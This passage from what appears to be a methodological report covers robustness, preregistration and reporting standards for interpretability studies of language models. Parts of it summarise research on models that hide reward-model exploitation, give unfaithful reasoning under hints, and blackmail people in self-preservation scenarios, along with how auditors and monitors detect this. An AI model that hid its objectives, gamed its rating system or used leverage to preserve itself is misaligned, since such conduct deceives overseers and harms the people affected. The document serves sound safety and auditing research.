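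*Thought Branches* studies unfaithful reasoning without a graph. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt and let the model continue from different points in that reasoning. The model gave the hinted answer more often when they kept more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. They conclude that a hint can bias many small steps of reasoning.

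This supports the coarse claim that a hint can shape reasoning that never mentions it. The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably show a rise too, and comparing the two would show how much the hint adds. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when it had a hint. The selection cannot explain that difference if the count covers all the reasoning the researchers collected. But none of this shows whether a model works backwards from a suggested answer, which is what the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku indicates.

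### How far independent confirmation reaches

One could reply that the scores don't matter once a separate test has confirmed the claim, because a bad reason for suspecting something does not make it false. If changing a group name in harmless comments changes the filter's decisions, the filter is sensitive to that name, even if the attribution score that led someone to check was arbitrary.

The strongest example is a blind test by Marks and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that rated its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a mixture of interpretability tools, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not find it.

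Marks and colleagues knew the model's hidden objective, so they could check each team's answer without trusting its methods, and the three correct answers would still be correct under any choice of norm or threshold. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so their success does not show how much the internal analysis contributed. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent (0.37³ is about 0.05). And because every team investigated a model with a hidden objective, the test could not measure how often they would raise a false alarm.

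A test confirms an attribution score less strongly when both depend on the same analyst choices. Zhou and colleagues used the same forms of ablation to select heads and to test them. They looked at answers when testing, so the test did more than repeat the selection, but a peculiarity of the ablation could still affect both.

Rival claims about which layers contain the important heads can also pass similar tests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scores heads by their contribution to a direction that two kinds of refusal share. Its top heads are in the last fifth of the layers in a Llama and a Qwen model, and more spread out in a Gemma model. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) scores heads by their attention to an empty reasoning section and finds the most influential ones in the lower layers. In both papers, ablating the top heads had a larger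 effect than ablating random heads, on the shared direction in the first paper and on refusals in the second.

Both sets of heads may well be involved in refusal, but neither test shows that refusal is located there, because neither shows that the rest of the model contributes little. Hase and colleagues found the same difficulty when editing facts, since edits succeeded at layers that tracing had not identified.

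An intervention therefore supports a claim only at the level of detail it tested. The claim that these heads affect refusals more than random heads do can still hold under a different scoring rule. But an analyst who claims that refusal depends mainly on these heads is also comparing them with every other component, and still has to defend the ranking.

### Why missed problems cost more

Confirmation also helps only with claims that someone decides to test. When a score wrongly indicates a problem, a follow-up experiment will usually expose the mistake, though this takes some time. Nobody runs that experiment if the score wrongly indicates that there is no problem. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks that interpretability creates.

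This affects how analysts should combine specifications. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, and that each of three independent specifications detects it 60 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time:

| Rule for starting a follow-up | Follow-ups | Flawed models missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one specification raises an alarm | 182 | 3 |
| At least two raise an alarm | 39 | 18 |

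The first rule requires about 143 more follow-ups and catches about 14 more flawed models, so it is worth using if missing a flaw is worse than doing ten extra follow-ups. Real specifications share much of their computation, which would shrink both differences. But the example shows why a standard that suits positive claims can be dangerous for reassuring ones. A claim that a component causes a behaviour should hold under most defensible specifications. When the claim is that a model does not use a group name or pursue a hidden goal, even one specification that contradicts it is a reason to look further.

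The finding about self-preservation in *Thought Branches* is a negative claim of this kind. It was consistent across four models, but it concerns only what causes blackmail. If models that write about their own survival turn out to blackmail people more often, a monitor should still look for such sentences, even if deleting them would not change what the model does.

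## Preregistration for interpretability studies

If one contrary specification is enough to cast doubt on a reassuring claim, an analyst who wants to keep the claim can decide afterwards that this specification was never defensible. Preregistration makes that harder because researchers deposit their plan beforehand with a service that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for preregistration in research on language technology, where the authors found only four papers that mentioned it. Researchers may still depart from their plan if the final paper lists the changes and the reasons for them.

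### What a registered plan can and cannot do

Researchers can find a plausible explanation for almost any result about a model's internals. They can say that a refusal circuit detects harmful words if it lies in the early layers, combines those words if it lies in the middle layers, and selects the response if it lies in the late layers. A reader who sees only the explanation can't tell whether the researchers expected the result. A prediction registered before the analysis could have failed, so its success is better evidence than an explanation written afterward.

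*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites findings from psychology that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

A preregistered plan can still be a bad one. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) measured how much a small frame of reference rotates when carried around a tiny loop in the activation space of Gemma 2 2B. He predicted more rotation in planes built from two features active on the text than in planes built from one active and one inactive feature. He also set a threshold for the smallest difference that would matter. A confidence interval entirely above the threshold would corroborate the prediction, one entirely below it would falsify the prediction, and one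 that included it would be inconclusive.

The interval fell below both the threshold and zero. Richards's log contrast of −0.29 means that the active planes showed about a quarter less rotation, if the logarithm is natural. He had published his rule and its one revision, so readers can check whether he predicted the reversal. But his later checks suggested that distortion in the measuring procedure might have caused the reversal, and no registration could rule that out.

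Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, had a similar problem with the registered comparison between discovered and random circuits, whose direction depended on circuit size.

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Rigor in AI* that applying a method correctly does little good if the assumptions behind it are baseless. An analyst who preregisters the L2 norm of a gradient as a measure of a word's contribution will still be measuring how sensitive the output is to that word, rather than how much the word contributed.

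### Objections and replies

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and researchers often can't say in advance what they will find. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) give the example of a 2019 study that found multilingual BERT transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structure. The researchers in that study could hardly have listed beforehand all the patterns that proved interesting.

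The usual reply is that exploratory work only needs to be labelled as exploratory, not registered. Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic answers that if readers trust registered work more, supervisors will steer students towards safe, predictable hypotheses. Researchers can also find an old paper that happens to predict their result and present the result as a test of it. These are good reasons not to require registration everywhere, but they are weaker objections to registering the second half of a project, when an analyst has found a few important heads on one set of prompts and wants to claim that they matter on others.

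A second objection, raised by Horton and colleagues in 2023, is that registration may not be worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can try many versions without leaving a record. To illustrate, she tested whether an irrelevant number in a prompt shifts a model's numerical estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and rules for outliers. Depending on the combination, the effect was negative, absent, or stronger than is typical in people.

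Her template therefore requires researchers to list every variant beforehand and report every one afterwards. Suppose an effect appears in any given model by chance half the time. A team that names three models in advance has a 1/8 chance of finding it in all three. A team that quietly tests six models has a 42/64 chance, or 66 percent, of finding it in at least three, and could then report only three successes in a paper that looks identical to the first team's.

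When experiments need few resources, researchers can also easily run a test first and register it later. Søgaard and colleagues imagine the physician Hippocrates examining ten soldiers with brain injuries, dropping the hypothesis that failed and registering the one that worked. The problem is worse with a public model, because rerunning the same prompts on the same weights will give practically the same attribution scores.

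van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish between a dataset and a system's outputs on it, and consider it fine to register when only the dataset exists. By that standard, an analyst can register a study of a public model as long as nobody on the team has computed the scores. Readers have to take this on trust. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter solution, which is to register before the model for the final test exists. A prompt tuned to give the desired result on one model frequently fails on another, so tuning in advance gains the researcher little. The plan must state which future models are eligible and how the researchers will choose among them.

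This suits claims about language models in general, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a particular model. It also requires researchers to write "the layer halfway through the model" instead of "layer 15". For a single model, the best available substitute may be new prompts from someone outside the team.

The last objection is that many registrations exist only in the researchers' own files. Git, which most of them use to record versions, takes the date of a change from the user's computer, and the user can set it to anything. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) argues that "The timestamp is a record, not a gate", and that nobody can revise a prediction afterwards without leaving evidence, but this second claim is true only if a copy exists outside the researcher's control. *Priced, not passed* (2026), a study of accounting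 agents, concedes that a version label in a private repository is not a public timestamp, and that publishing the file later doesn't prove when it was written.

Even an accurate timestamp may prove little. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, one rule was written twelve minutes before the first result and another one minute before, because the code was ready and only the rule was missing. The paper says that its record "establishes order, not independence". *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) tries to show that no test came before the plan. Its authors searched the logs of 1,504 earlier sessions with their models and found no sign of one, but those logs are also their own records.

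Depositing the plan with a third party establishes its date with little effort. OSF keeps a plan private for up to four years and AsPredicted indefinitely, so researchers needn't fear that a rival will take the idea. Neither service can detect whether someone has already run the experiment, or has registered several contradictory plans and will cite only the successful one.

Søgaard and colleagues also worry that negative results are hard to establish, because one working setup is enough to show that a technique can help, but showing that it doesn't help requires trying every setup. Registering a list of alternative specifications eases this difficulty by limiting the negative claim to those on the list. They conclude that venues should require registration only for work that tests a hypothesis and concerns an application where mistakes have serious consequences. This would exempt most interpretability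 papers, but not one claiming that a model has no hidden goal. The registered plan for such a paper should state how many specifications with contrary results will trigger a follow-up.

### What researchers have registered

Several interpretability studies from the second half of 2026 had registered plans. Mahale, whose paper is dated 12 August, fixed the thresholds on 6 August and labelled the plan in a public repository before the main run. Under one rule, a claim would count as unstable if its flip rate and the whole confidence interval were above 0.20. Mahale also drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome, and kept a file of deviations that allowed additions but no edits. Each entry states whether Mahale made the decision before or after seeing the result it affected. When one family of confidence intervals proved unusable, Mahale reported those estimates without intervals, because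 choosing a new formula at that point would have been an instance of the flexibility under study.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) registered an activation-patching study in stages, fixing the criteria for each stage before its data came in. The researchers chose heads and feedforward blocks on one set of examples and verified them on another. Attention to the records of interest peaked in the last layer, but patching there had no effect. An analyst who could choose between attention and patching after seeing these results could have called the last layer either the most or the least important.

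Partial registration is common. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) registered four of its five experiments. It settled the design of the other in advance but not the analysis, so it doesn't call that result confirmatory. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated scoring, marks its unregistered analyses and adds outcomes to the registered file without changing the rules. It reports one of its primary outcomes as "not resolved".

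*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) gives the most detailed accounting. Of its 88 registered predictions, 83 were recorded before their results, two were not, and three have no recorded time to compare. Readers can't check this directly, because the repository is private and the server's log is available only on request.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) studies the prompts and settings around a model, not its internals. Xu and Chen publicly registered their fourth experiment on OSF but forgot to record fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first replication run, so they call all of the experiment's results descriptive. This is stricter than most readers would demand, but it spares them from judging whether the omission mattered.

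### Templates and venue policies

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI venues do not require preregistration. They also cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration had made projects longer and more stressful but still recommended it. NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021.

Some fields go further and offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before the researchers carry it out. If the plan is accepted, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no language-technology journal that offered this. Some software engineering conferences now do. MSR's *Call for Registered Reports* (mining software repositories, 2027) and ICSME's *Call for Registrations* (software maintenance, 2026) both describe a two-stage process run with a journal.

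Interpretability venues have so far put more effort into checking published results than into preregistration. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026), from a workshop on interpreting language models, announces a special track on reproducibility and reliability, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) makes a long-running reproducibility challenge an official part of the conference. Both reward people for finding fragile claims after publication. Vaccaro proposes that venues ask every author whether they preregistered and, if not, why.

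Existing preregistration templates omit analysis choices that matter in attribution studies. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' form for experiments covers hypotheses, measurements, parameter settings and data. Vaccaro's adds the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding responses and a history of pilot tests. It also allows staged designs, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 percent. Neither form has a field for the baseline, norm, pooling rule or layer, so an analyst could complete either one and still choose freely among all the options this report has described.

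### A worked registration

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chat model's refusals depend more on the verb in a request or on its object, and they expect the verb to matter more. All details and numbers in this example are invented.

They measure refusal by a score y, the log probability that the response opens with "I can't" minus the log probability that it opens with "Here's how". For each request, a writer supplies a harmless verb and a harmless object with the same numbers of tokens as the originals. Since only two words vary, four runs of the model give exact Shapley values:

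| Request | y as written | Verb replaced | Object replaced | Both replaced | Verb's score | Object's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steal a car (clean, table) | 5 | −4 | 3 | −5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| build a bomb (paint, shed) | 6 | 2 | −5 | −5 | 2 | 9 |

Replacing "steal" lowers y by 9 if the object is still "car" and by 8 if it is already "table", so the verb's score is 8.5. The verb leads by 7 in the first request and the object leads by 7 in the second. A researcher who wrote the requests by hand could get either answer, so the registration has to settle where they come from before anything else:

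| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model | One open-weight chat model, identified by a fingerprint of its weights |
| Prompts | 700 random requests with one verb and one object from a named public collection; someone who sees no scores rewords them as "How do I [verb] a [object]?" |
| Pilot | 100 of the requests, with a list of everything the team tried on them |
| Held-out set | The other 600 in a fixed random order; the team uses the first 400 that the model refuses as written and answers with both words replaced |
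| Output explained | The score y |
| Baseline | The embeddings of the request with both words replaced |
| Method | Integrated gradients, with enough steps for the scores to add up to within 1 percent of the change in y |
| Norm | None; the team adds up the signed entries |
| Pooling rule | Sum over a word's subtokens |
| Layer | Input embeddings |
| Main result | D, the average of the verb's score minus the object's score, with a 95 percent bootstrap interval |

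The team chose integrated gradients because it also plans to study longer requests, for which running every combination of words would take too long. It wants to measure each whole word's net contribution, so it excludes L2 norms, means over subtokens and scores from middle layers, which measure other things. It will label any results from these alternatives exploratory.

Four other choices have a defensible alternative:

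- Output: y, or the gap between the logits of "I" and "Here" as the first token.
- Baseline: the first writer's replacement words, or a second writer's.
- Method: integrated gradients, or the exact Shapley values.
- Wording: "How do I", or "Tell me how to".

That makes 16 specifications, and the team commits to reporting all of them. The first option in each line is the main specification, which decides the verdict:

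| Interval for D | Verdict | Wording of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 1 | Supports the prediction | "For requests of this form from this collection, the verb contributes more to the model's refusal score than the object does." |
| Includes 1 | Inconclusive | "We cannot tell whether the verb contributes materially more." |
| Entirely below 1 | Counts against the prediction | "The verb does not contribute materially more than the object." |

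If the interval lies entirely below −1, the team will add that the object contributes more. If fewer than 300 requests qualify, it will make no claim. The team considers a difference of 1 in y, which multiplies the odds of "I can't" against "Here's how" by about 2.7, the smallest effect worth reporting. If D varies between requests with a standard deviation of 6, then 400 requests give a standard error of 0.3. With a true difference of 2, the study would then support the prediction just over 90 percent of the time.

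The team may publish the supporting sentence without qualification only if D exceeds 1 in all 16 specifications. Otherwise, the team must state in that sentence which choices the claim depends on.

The score y could also be a poor guide to what the model does. The team therefore registers a second prediction, that replacing only the verb will turn more refusals into answers than replacing only the object. If this prediction fails, the team must state in its published claim that the result concerns the score and did not carry over to the model's responses. The plan includes the code used to classify responses as refusals, because Li and colleagues lacked such code when they tried to reproduce a published count.

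The researchers deposit all of this on OSF before they score any held-out request. If they later find a bug, they record the date, state whether they had already seen the results, and report D both with and without the correction.

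## Reporting how robust an attribution result is

The team in the refusal example has promised to report 16 specifications. If D exceeds 1 in 13 of them, readers will want to know whether that counts as robust and which choice produced the three exceptions. Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to answer. Barez and colleagues observe that different methods come with incompatible metrics and want to judge all methods on the same five dimensions, including stability. Other groups have proposed more specific standards, which measure quite different things.

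### Stability across resamples

Méloux and colleagues suggest a numerical threshold for circuit stability. The researcher draws at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, runs circuit discovery on each, and computes the Jaccard overlap of every pair of circuits. If the mean overlap is above 0.8, the researcher can call the circuit stable. Otherwise, the researcher should warn readers in the paper. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89 percent of their edges. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative, and their own circuits averaged only 0.561.

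The test can take little compute. Edge attribution patching averages scores over prompts, so a researcher who saves each prompt's scores can resample them without running the model again. ACDC needs a full rerun for every sample.

However, a high mean overlap can hide disagreement between samples. Suppose 90 of 100 samples give one circuit and the other ten give a second circuit that shares no edges with the first. The mean overlap is 0.82, which passes the threshold, yet one sample in ten leads to a different explanation. The overlaps for GPT-2 small did sometimes cluster around several values, so papers should plot all of them. The measure also counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core can fall below the threshold if it has many unimportant edges that vary between samples.

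Ties between scores can produce a high overlap by accident. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the top ten attention heads of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule and fell sharply when they broke them at random. Suppose 100 heads tie in each of two unrelated models. Software that takes the first ten on its list will pick the same ten heads in both, while random picks would have about one head in common. Sheng and Fu want papers to state which kind of circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

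The bootstrap also keeps the method fixed, so even a perfect overlap is no evidence of what another analyst's ablation would give. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend varying the settings too, including the strength of the intervention. When they added noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2, a pattern they could not have found by testing only one amplitude.

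Researchers may also keep adding prompts until a component's effect looks clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid no matter how often the researcher checks the results.

### Agreement across specifications

Mahale proposes a standard that applies to the claim instead of the circuit. A company could file a claim with a regulator if the claim's modal share were at least 1 − α, where α is a tolerance such as 5, 10 or 20 percent. The company would have to list the specifications, cite a source for each option, and publish the code that turns circuits into claims. It would also have to report the flip rate and how many specifications it discarded under each option. The regulator would not need to decide which option is correct.

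On GPT-2 small, the modal share was 0.411, below the loosest requirement of 0.80. For the vaguest version of the claim, which had only two possible values, the modal share was 0.729, which also fell short.

The loosest requirement, a modal share of 0.80, is quite lenient. At that share, the flip rate is between 0.32 and 0.36, so two analysts would disagree about a third of the time. That is well above Mahale's own preregistered threshold of 0.20, so a company could file a claim that counts as unstable in the same study. A flip rate of 0.20 or lower requires a modal share of at least 0.89.

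Agreement is also easy to achieve when a claim carries little information. Mahale's large random circuits all led to the same claim, so they would pass an agreement test at any tolerance. A regulator would need a separate test of whether the circuits perform the task.

Running the specifications takes most of the effort. Mahale made 1,320 discovery runs and judged each with four metrics and three cut-offs. A regulator could not avoid this work by prescribing one setting, because fixing the metric left most of the disagreement in place and fixing any other setting lowered the flip rate by about 0.03 or less. Someone who looked only at the circuits would also have chosen the wrong setting to fix, because the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts explained 79 percent of the variation in circuit size, while the metric explained less than 1 percent.

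### Stated assumptions and public review

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a reporting standard similar to what economists already practice, with no threshold that a paper must pass. Authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions the claim needs, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed.

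One assumption about the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" is that it includes every route by which the model finds the right name. Another is that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant route. A high faithfulness score doesn't test either assumption, and the circuit's backup heads show that dormant routes are a real concern in this model.

Lin and Liu read ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts only illustrate the problem.

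A larger check of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. They agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57 percent of cases (kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. The low agreement also suggests that reviewers would often disagree about whether a paper had complied.

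Disclosure requires little more than some writing and one extra test. However, a paper can state all its assumptions and still report a result that changes with the pooling rule. Authors can also avoid the requirement by leaving out causal language, while readers still draw causal conclusions.

Some problems are visible only across several papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) published one explanation of how the networks do this, and Stander and colleagues (2024) published a conflicting one. Both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) then found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly. A bootstrap within either study could have shown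 a stable result without revealing the conflict.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time, and trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. For example, a researcher retested the GPT-2 name circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but reported this in a comment on a blog post.

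Such a platform depends on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any. Well-known claims would probably get most attention. Review after publication may also come too late for a developer who has to decide about a release this month.

### Showing which choice matters

Readers can see from a modal share of 0.6 that specifications disagree, but not why. Many analysts look for the reason by regressing the results on the choices behind them. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) introduces DECIDE, a more direct method that compares specifications that differ in only one choice.

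Six specifications from the film review are enough to show how it works. The table has a 1 where "Eastwood" was the top word and a 0 where it was not:

| Score | Sum | Average | Larger piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, signs dropped | 1 | 0 | 0 |

1. To measure the importance of the pooling rule, the analyst computes the variance within each row, where only the pooling rule changes. It is 0.222 in both rows, so the average is 0.222.
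2. To measure the importance of the score, the analyst does the same within each column. The variances are 0, 0 and 0.25, with an average of 0.083. The pooling rule matters more.
3. To find the effect of each choice on its own, the analyst averages first and then takes the variance. The column averages are 1, 0 and 0.5, which gives 0.167 for the pooling rule. The row averages are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.028 for the score.
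4. The remaining 0.056 in each case comes from the interaction between the two choices. Here, the score matters only if the analyst takes the larger piece.

Regression tends to fail when choices interact. In the multiverse about hurricane names, one choice was whether to take the logarithm of the damage a storm caused. This choice ranked third of seven by total importance but last in an ordinary regression, and 99.9 percent of its influence came through interactions.

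An average can also hide a rare but serious effect. Rewolinski and colleagues built an artificial example with twelve yes-or-no choices, one of which lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points, but only when six others all had a particular setting. That choice ranked last when they averaged the variances and first when they looked for the largest change each choice could cause. The largest change is more useful for assessing a claim that a model has no dangerous flaw.

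Readers also need to see which combinations of choices lead to which results. A density plot of the results leaves out the choices. A specification curve becomes unreadable as the number of combinations grows, which is why Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only some of their 1,728 hurricane specifications. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, draw a decision tree instead. At each branch, the software splits the specifications by the choice that best separates high results from low ones. It then removes branches that explain little and plots every result beside its branch.

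In the full tree for the six film-review specifications, summing always puts the name first, averaging never does, and taking the larger piece does so only with the gradient norm. In the tree for a hurricane multiverse of 144 specifications, only one combination of four choices consistently gives negative estimates.

Choosing how much to prune the tree adds another degree of freedom. Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering the threshold or labelling it exploratory, and listing every choice in a table because pruning can remove some from the tree. The tree may also place a choice far down if it affects the result only through interactions with other choices, since splitting on it first achieves nothing. DECIDE and the tree therefore work well together, but neither can show whether an option was defensible.

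### When specifications select circuits of different sizes

Pooling all specifications can even reverse a comparison. In Mahale's study, discovered circuits disagreed less often than random ones among pairs of the same size, but more often across all pairs:

| Pairs of circuits | Share of all pairs | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 21% | 0.275 | 0.423 |
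| Different sizes | 79% | 0.850 | 0.743 |
| All | 100% | 0.732 | 0.677 |

Pairs of circuits of different sizes make up most of the total. Many of the random pairs agree because large random circuits all lead to the same claim, whereas discovered circuits lead to different claims as they grow. Of the claims that described a circuit as sparse, 74 percent named late layers, while 84 percent of those that described it as distributed named early layers.

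Much of the apparent contradiction between "early" and "late" therefore comes from differences in circuit size. The pooled flip rate does not show this, but a tree that included size would probably show it near the top. The same problem can arise whenever a cut-off decides how many words, heads or neurons an analyst keeps. In such cases, papers should report results for each size alongside any pooled figure.

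### Padding, cost and checklists

Near-identical specifications can inflate a modal share, as in the film review. An author could therefore add more of them until a claim met Mahale's criterion, and a critic could add weak alternatives until it failed.

Linde and colleagues recommend multiverse analysis in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, but they cite the political science multiverse that Auspurg criticised, which had 3.6 billion combinations, as an example of taking the method too far. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) proposes running only specifications that fit causal assumptions researchers are prepared to defend. When this rule was applied to three well-known multiverses, one finding looked fragile, the instability of another was found to come from specifications that the assumptions ruled out, and the verdict on the third was reversed.

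For attribution scores, a similar rule would be to group specifications by estimand and ask for a named defender of each option. This rule would not remove near-duplicates, since each may be defensible. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) measures distances between the results of specifications, which can reveal clusters. But two different methods may fall in the same cluster because they agree, and their agreement is evidence that the result is robust. Analysts should therefore merge only options whose procedures are nearly the same, and should do so before they see the results.

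The computing required is a stronger objection to varying baselines, layers and ablations than to varying other choices. Once an analyst has saved the gradients, trying another norm, pooling rule or cut-off takes almost no computing. Three baselines, three norms, four pooling rules and three cut-offs give 108 specifications, but the model has to process the prompts for only three of them, one per baseline.

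If every specification needs its own run, the analyst can change one choice at a time. Five choices with three options each then take 11 runs instead of 243. This would miss interactions like the one in the hurricane study, so the analyst should also run some combinations that theory suggests might matter. Rewolinski and colleagues propose estimating importance from a well-chosen subset of specifications, but leave that for future work.

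Researchers may still satisfy a checklist and learn nothing. Lan and colleagues warn of a false sense of rigour, and Linde and colleagues fear that a threshold for pruning could become "another p < .05". The standards above give some reason for concern, since a one-edge circuit can easily pass the bootstrap test and a large random circuit can pass Mahale's. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from boilerplate, which their own coders found hard. A partial remedy is to ask for results that could count against the author's claim, such as the score of a random circuit on the same test.

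### What cheap reanalysis changes

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry. The agents reproduced 77.4 percent of 2,190 claims. Most failures came from problems with the data, such as records that were no longer available, and 11 percent came from mistakes by the agents.

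Liu and colleagues then had six AI analysts look for defensible alternatives that would change the conclusions of the 579 findings the agents had fully reproduced. The analysts linked major changes to 55 findings, or 9.5 percent. Only 14 of these came from two or more analysts, so a single AI analyst would have missed many of them.

Most of the candidates may be false alarms. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of the alternative analyses and judged that nine did not establish an important change. In one of the nine, an agent used a broader definition of bone cancer, which added 3,974 records and turned two non-significant improvements in survival into significant ones. The expert thought the new definition covered a different group of patients and was probably less defensible than the original. The tenth case, about trends in a rare cancer of the head and neck, needs further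 review.

These results suggest that the 579 findings are fairly robust, but the test left out findings that the agents could not fully reproduce, some of which may be fragile. The structured part of the search also changed only one choice at a time, so it could have missed interactions between choices.

Attribution studies should be easier to rerun than cancer studies if the model's weights are public and the authors release their prompts. Judging the alternative analyses will be harder. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that AI can build a multiverse, but that too many poorly justified options can hide a real effect. Easy reanalysis also helps a researcher who wants a particular answer, because an agent can try hundreds of specifications in private. Liu and colleagues cite work in which changing the AI analyst's persona shifted the results even when the analyses remained rigorous. Authors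 who use agents should therefore publish the instructions they gave the agents and a full log of what the agents tried.

### A minimum for three uses

How much to report should depend on what readers will do with the result. An exploratory figure may only suggest an experiment, while a claim in a safety decision may persuade a developer to skip one. A reasonable minimum would be:

| | Exploratory figure | Published claim | Claim used in a safety decision |
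|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Output, prompts, baseline, method, norm, pooling rule, layer and cut-off, including software defaults | Also the code and raw scores | Also a plan registered beforehand |
| Alternatives | One other option for the choice most likely to matter | All defensible specifications, with a reason for each option and a count of failed runs | Also options from someone outside the team |
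| Summary | Both versions of the figure | Modal share, flip rate and the importance of each choice, separated by size where size varies | Also the least favourable result, and a tolerance fixed in advance |
| Prompts | How many, and how the analyst chose them | At least 100 bootstrap samples, and a test on new prompts | Also prompts typical of the model's intended use |
| Check on the model | None, if the caption makes no causal claim | An intervention with a random comparison, and the assumptions behind any causal claim | Also a direct test of behaviour, and the method's miss rate on planted problems |

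The table sets no universal threshold for overlap or modal share because the right tolerance depends on how serious a mistake would be. If even one specification contradicts a claim that a model is free of some problem, that claim needs a follow-up. For other claims, authors can use Méloux and colleagues' 0.8 and Mahale's tolerances as reference points, as long as they also show that the circuit works.

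An exploratory figure could report that the actor's name matters most in the film review, showing the summed and averaged scores side by side. The name ranked first in only three of eight specifications for a single review, which is too little evidence for a published claim about the model. For a developer deciding whether to release the classifier, the best next step would be to swap actors' names in several hundred reviews and count how often the label changes.
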